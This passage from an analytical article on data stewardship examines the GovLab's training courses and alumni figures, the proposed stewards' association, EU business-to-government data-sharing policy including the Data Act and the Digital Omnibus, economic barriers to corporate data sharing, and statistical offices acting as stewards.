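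The risk assessment covers possible partners, each stage in the life of the data from collection to reuse, and the risk of not sharing. For example, a map of clinics could help ambulances find them, but in a war it could also help an attacker.

The order of these steps varies between courses. In Turin, participants studied models of access before they assessed risk. The longer curriculum in Data Stewards Academy's *Programs tailored to every data stewardship journey* returns to matching after the risk assessment. This seems better, because a risk discovered late can then still change the form of access or stop the project.

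The remaining steps cover what follows the analysis. Participants plan how to present the results to people who can act on them, and learn to compare averages with the experience of those affected. For example, a country may have enough clinics on average while some districts have none. Participants also choose indicators to show whether the project helped. Finally, they plan how to make reuse a normal part of their organisation's work, including by identifying who could act as steward and writing a job description.

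The Canvas is a sensible checklist, and starting from a question should prevent some of the waste of publishing data nobody wants. But it can't give its users the authority that the GovLab considers essential to the role, since someone may complete every step and still work for an employer who refuses to create the post. The course assignment is also quite modest. Participants in the second Berlin course had to present their plans in four slides and five minutes, followed by questions (Behluli and Mejia Pardo, 2025, *Apply Now*).

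### How many stewards has the academy trained?

In July 2025 Behluli put the alumni network at "more than 160 trained data stewards", but she and Mejia Pardo put it at around 100 in a call for applications published the same month. The academy's figures for individual courses, excluding Milan, add up to 164, but that includes 19 people who took the Berlin course that autumn, leaving at most 145 by July. Adding the 20 people on the 2023 cities course would raise that to at most 165, unless the academy's total of 80 for Microsoft's courses already includes them. The alumni each won a place on a small course and wrote a strategy.

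The GovLab reported "8,500+ learners" in March 2026 but does not define a learner. Only about 200 people can have taken the courses with limited places, so the total must include many others. Most of them probably watched the LinkedIn Learning video, and some may have attended webinars. By June the academy's home page listed more than 9,500 learners, an increase that bootcamps for 20 people could not have produced in three months. The figure of about 200 is more relevant to the growth of a profession, though an hour's video may be a good introduction to the subject.

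The academy reports 80 strategies from the Microsoft courses, 30 from the two Berlin courses and 13 from Turin, but not how many employers carried them out. Neither The GovLab's 2026 history nor The Data Tank's *A Year in Review*, which covers the 2024 bootcamps, evaluates whether graduates got jobs as data stewards or started collaborations that lasted.

Individual accounts are favourable but hard to interpret. Juliana Outes Velarde, a senior data steward at the University of Oxford's Government Outcomes Lab, said that the bootcamp had taught her to ask first what the data was for, according to The Data Tank's report of its own event. In a testimonial published by the academy, Jaime Lees, chief data officer of Arlington County in Virginia, wrote that she had immediately used something from every class. The entry requirements make the effect on careers even harder to judge. The first course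 was for people who already worked on data partnerships or served those who did, and applicants for the second Berlin course had to show how their current job related to the training. Many graduates with a steward's duties may therefore have had them before they applied.

The fullest account from outside the two organisations concerns Nicolas Diaz, the chief innovation and data officer of Syracuse, New York, who took the first course soon after starting his job. He told Wray, in *The rise of the data steward*, that the course had rid him of the idea that a city only needs to collect a lot of data and let AI find the connections. He also said that "publishing with purpose", which the course described as releasing data to meet a known need, was shaping his office's plans.

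However, the main project he described was to replace paper records in the city's water finance department and perhaps use the billing data to spot leaks. This would reuse data within the city government, which is closer to a chief data officer's usual work than to opening data to outsiders. Syracuse did use Facebook's mobility data during the pandemic, in the kind of partnership the GovLab promotes, but that began before Diaz was appointed. He expected that several people might share the steward's responsibilities. The course seems to have changed how he thought about data without leading the city to create a data steward post.

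### A professional association

In February 2025 Verhulst proposed an international association of data stewards from all sectors. It would standardise their practices, argue for more resources and support their professional development. He saw it as a remedy for confusion about what stewardship means, resistance inside organisations and a shortage of money.

Unlike a training programme, an association could set a standard that employers recognise, and its membership list could serve as the directory that the GovLab planned in 2018. It could also give stewards some outside support when their employer wants to share data carelessly or not at all, as professional bodies sometimes do for doctors and engineers. But Verhulst's proposal is a single paragraph that does not cover who would qualify, who would pay or whether the association could discipline its members. The association would also need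 enough working stewards to join, and without a count of them, it is hard to know whether it would represent an existing profession or be another attempt to create one.

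## Data stewards in European Union policy and official statistics

In late 2018 the European Commission asked the High-Level Expert Group on Business-to-Government Data Sharing, whose 23 members included Verhulst, how public bodies could get more use out of data held by companies. The group's 2020 report, *Towards a European strategy on business-to-government data sharing for the public interest*, recommended that data stewards become "a recognised function" in both companies and public bodies, and that the Commission encourage a network of them.

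The group's reasons were close to the GovLab's. It said that business-to-government (B2G) projects depended on individual enthusiasts and mostly remained isolated pilots. It added that nobody passed on the lessons from each pilot, so the next team had to solve the same legal and practical problems again, and that in an emergency this delay could lead to deaths. The group wanted every organisation to have a single point of contact who could define the problem, find the right data, check its quality and win the trust of both sides.

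As evidence of a shortage, the group cited a forecast that the EU could have more than 1.5 million unfilled jobs for data professionals by 2025. That figure covers the whole data workforce, so it is weak evidence that companies lack people to deal with requests from governments.

The group also made stewards responsible for judging whether a company should charge the market price for its data, offer a discount or give it away. It accepted that a chief data officer or chief digital officer might already do some of the steward's work, and suggested combining these tasks in one role.

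In a footnote, the group warned readers not to confuse this steward with the one in data management. It wrote that both jobs involve similar technical tasks, such as looking after quality, standards and metadata, but that the B2G steward also works with outsiders and keeps everyone agreed on a project's aims. This describes an expanded version of the older job, which is hard to reconcile with Verhulst's later insistence that strategic stewardship is something different.

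The group took its definition of a data steward and its chart of the steward's five functions from Verhulst's 2018 article, so its recommendation was not an independent endorsement. The group also offered no new evidence that stewards make projects succeed. The recommendation does show that people with varied backgrounds found the idea acceptable. In his foreword, the group's rapporteur, Alberto Alemanno, complained that most efforts prepared companies to supply data and neglected the public authorities that were supposed to use it, which is a reason to want stewards in public authorities as well as companies.

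### The promised network

The European Commission did not commit itself to the proposal. Its *Experts say privately held data available in the European Union should be…* (2020) listed stewards among the recommendations and described the report as possible input for future initiatives. The European strategy for data, published the same day, stated only that a network of stewards "will be further explored".

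In March 2020 the GovLab and company members of the expert group pledged to design that network within 120 days. The GovLab does not appear to have published a design by the July deadline or since. In 2025 Verhulst proposed an international association quite similar to the promised network.

### What the Data Act requires

The EU legislated for access to data but left companies to decide who should handle it. Chapter V of the Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), which has applied since 12 September 2025, obliges companies to supply data when a public body demonstrates either of two kinds of "exceptional need" for it.

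One is a public emergency, such as a flood or an epidemic. The public body must show that it cannot get the data quickly enough in another way. It can ask for personal data if non-personal data would not be enough. All but the smallest companies must supply the data free of charge.

The other case is a specific task in the public interest that the law assigns to the public body, such as producing official statistics or helping an area recover from an emergency. Here the body can ask only for non-personal data, and only after trying every other way to get it, including offering to buy it at the market rate. Small companies are exempt, and others can usually claim their costs and a reasonable margin.

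In the earlier flood example, the city's emergency office could therefore require the phone company to provide counts of phones in each district. But a transport planner who wanted the same counts a year later to redesign the bus routes would have to point to a law that assigned the task, show that the city could not carry it out without the data, and show that the city could not buy the counts.

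The Data Act does not require companies to appoint a data steward. A company that wants to refuse or change a data request must respond within five working days in an emergency and within 30 in other cases, but it can assign this work to anyone. The closest title in the law is "data coordinator", which belongs to a public authority. A country that makes several regulators responsible for enforcing the Act must choose one of them as data coordinator, to help them cooperate and to assist the organisations that the Act covers.

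EU legislators could have required data stewards by law. The General Data Protection Regulation had set a precedent by obliging many organisations to appoint a data protection officer.

### Limiting the duty to emergencies

Two months after the Data Act began to apply, the European Commission proposed to narrow it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, would remove the general public-interest ground for requiring companies to supply data. Public bodies could require it only to deal with a public emergency or its aftermath. The Commission said governments should have enough data for events such as massive floods or a pandemic without burdening companies further.

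The Commission expected the change to save companies €20 million, according to Verhulst's *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* (2025). This is a small sum for an economy the size of the EU's, which suggests the Commission did not expect public bodies to use the wider duty often.

Verhulst objected that the proposal makes B2G sharing a last resort, contrary to the expert group's advice. He argued that the proposal makes data stewards more necessary. Emergency requests come with short deadlines, so a company needs someone who knows what data it holds, has already tested ways to anonymise it and can deal with the authorities. Work such as transport planning and climate modelling would depend on voluntary sharing, which companies would also need someone to negotiate. He hoped that a steward who handled emergency requests well would earn the trust needed for voluntary partnerships.

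Verhulst's argument about emergencies is sensible but overstated. He calls stewardship "the only mechanism" that can make the strict rules workable, but a company could also give its legal team an inventory of data and a procedure for the occasional request. His argument about voluntary sharing is better, because if the law no longer helps the transport planner, it matters more whether anyone at the phone company is willing to consider a request.

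However, the Omnibus would also weaken a company's reasons for hiring a steward. Under the current law, a steward can tell reluctant managers that a public body may be able to demand the data anyway, so they might as well agree on good terms. If the proposal passed, that argument would apply only in emergencies. Verhulst may therefore be right that companies would be less interested in having stewards even though society would need them more.

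EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal with an argument that did not rely on stewards. It warned that a rule limited to emergencies may be ineffective for other public-interest uses and still leaves room to interpret "emergency" broadly.

In June, a draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), tried to address vague definitions. Under the draft, a public body could request data to respond to an emergency only if the authorities had officially determined or declared one, and recovery would begin once they declared it over. The draft also allowed requests for official statistics related to an emergency.

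The member states agreed their position on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The disputes Rudl describes were about cookie banners and the use of personal data to train AI.

The European Parliament still has to agree its position before the two sides can negotiate. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft in June with additional provisions on oversight of the Data Act. In October Rudl wrote that Parliament was due to reach a position in February 2027. In early December *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the talks in Parliament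 had paused because of divisions within the EPP, Parliament's largest political group. The February date now looks optimistic, and the wider duty remains in force in the meantime.

### What stops companies from sharing

Verhulst argues for stewards on the assumption that much useful data goes unshared because nobody has the job of sharing it. The High-Level Expert Group agreed that this was a problem, but it also described three economic barriers that could remain even with an excellent steward in place.

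Companies often have little to gain from sharing data. When the Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to buy data on cross-border parcel deliveries, several delivery firms refused because they feared that the Commission would use the data to justify new regulation. Other companies worry about helping their competitors. A city travel app that combines buses, taxis and hire bikes needs data from all the operators. Each may be willing to share if enough of the others do, but an operator that expects to lose customers to its rivals has reason to stay out.

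Data sharing is also expensive to arrange. The two sides have to find each other, negotiate a contract, and clean and reformat the data, all before they know whether the data will be useful. Afterwards, the company still risks somebody leaking the data or breaking the agreement.

The third barrier is monopoly. A booking platform is the only source of its own reservation records, so a city that wants them may have to pay whatever the platform asks. The Joint Research Centre once bought a valuable dataset at a large discount because it did not plan to use the data commercially, but several other times it could not get data at a reasonable price. The group admitted there was little systematic evidence on how common this problem is.

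Suppose a platform's data would save a city €500,000 and cost the platform €50,000 to prepare. Sharing it would produce a net gain of €450,000 for society, but the platform would lose €50,000. A steward who knew where the data was and had a standard contract ready might reduce the cost to €20,000, but the platform would still lose money unless it valued the goodwill or the city paid. If the city offered to pay, a steward loyal to the platform might reasonably ask for €400,000.

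Stewards therefore help most by reducing the cost of arranging projects. This benefit is substantial because every project incurs that cost, and a company cannot learn from a law where its own data is. Stewards can also respond to questions that no legislator foresaw. Their main tool against the other two barriers is persuasion.

The group cited a survey of 129 companies in which 66% named denial of access as the main obstacle to data sharing and 54% named legal uncertainty. But the survey was part of a study of sharing between companies, and the figures do not show whether the refusals came from a lack of staff or a lack of interest. A steward would help much more if the problem was a lack of staff.

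Payment directly addresses a company's lack of incentive to share data. The group considered four levels of payment: nothing, the cost of supplying the data, that cost plus a fair return, and the full market price. It preferred free access for purposes such as disaster relief, and also suggested tax incentives and public recognition. Paying the cost plus a fair return would be enough to get the platform in the example to share its data without giving it most of the city's gain. But a public body that offers this price may be unable to make a monopolist accept it.

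A legal duty can cover companies that would never volunteer. It also binds competitors equally, which answers the objection that voluntary corporate responsibility puts willing companies at a disadvantage. Some countries already had such duties when the group wrote. Finland required forest owners to share information about the management of their forests, and Britain gave its statisticians access to new sources of company data.

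The drawback of a legal duty is that legislators have to specify in advance who can ask for what, and a reluctant company may do only the minimum. The group also feared that companies would face different rules in each member state, which was one reason it wanted action at EU level. It asked the Commission only to "explore" a framework that would include data-sharing requirements, after a thorough study of the costs and benefits.

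Combining these remedies makes the most sense because they address different barriers. A legal duty gives a steward an answer to managers who see no reason to share, and rules on compensation limit what a monopolist can charge. The steward can make compliance quicker and safer, and can suggest a better dataset than the one the public body requested. The group also wanted each country to have a body that would advise both sides and help settle disputes, which would be especially useful to small towns that cannot afford their own experts.

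The Data Act put part of this combination into law. It created a duty to share data, rules on payment and regulators to enforce them, but it did not provide for stewards. The Omnibus would keep the duty only for emergencies, when companies are already most willing to help, as they showed in the pandemic, and remove it for routine public work, where they are likely to be more reluctant.

### Statistical offices as data stewards

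Official statisticians stand to lose less from the Omnibus than transport planners do, because separate laws give them access to company data. Governments have long required companies to answer statistical surveys, generally without payment, and in 2024 the EU revised its law on European statistics to give statistical offices better access to privately held data. The Council's June draft keeps emergency statistics in the Data Act because the revised statistics law does not cover emergencies.

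Statisticians also use the word "steward", but usually in a different sense. New Zealand has had a Government Chief Data Steward since 2017. The chief executive of Stats NZ, the national statistical office, holds the post and leads work on how government agencies collect, manage and use data, including by setting common standards. The aim is to make public data more consistent and trustworthy, so that agencies can combine it and use it to make decisions.

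New Zealand's data steward is closer to the data-management sense of the term, applied to a whole government. The role overlaps with the GovLab's sense where the steward encourages agencies to open their data to researchers and the public. But the steward does not work inside a company or specialise in partnerships with outsiders, and the post existed before Verhulst set out his five functions in 2018. He had recommended data stewards in his 2017 article on corporate responsibility, though there is no apparent evidence that New Zealand took the idea from him.

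The United Nations Statistical Commission, which brings together the world's chief statisticians, has a working group on data stewardship. The group mainly considers what role national statistical offices should play as governments use more kinds of data. An office might only produce statistics, or it might also set standards for other ministries, help them link their records and advise them on using data ethically. In this debate the steward is usually an institution with responsibilities across government, whereas the GovLab initially described a person or team inside a single organisation.

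The UN work began after the GovLab's campaign, so the campaign may have influenced it. Verhulst has also advised statisticians directly, as a member of an expert group for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, on using company data in official statistics. But the shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence, because the statisticians could just as easily have taken the term from data management or New Zealand, and no document appears to credit the GovLab with the idea.

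The two kinds of steward could still be useful to each other. A statistical office that wants phone records to estimate daily commuting can set standards for the resulting figures and protect the people in the data, but it needs someone at the phone company who can explain how the network counts a phone and will warn the office before the company changes its method.
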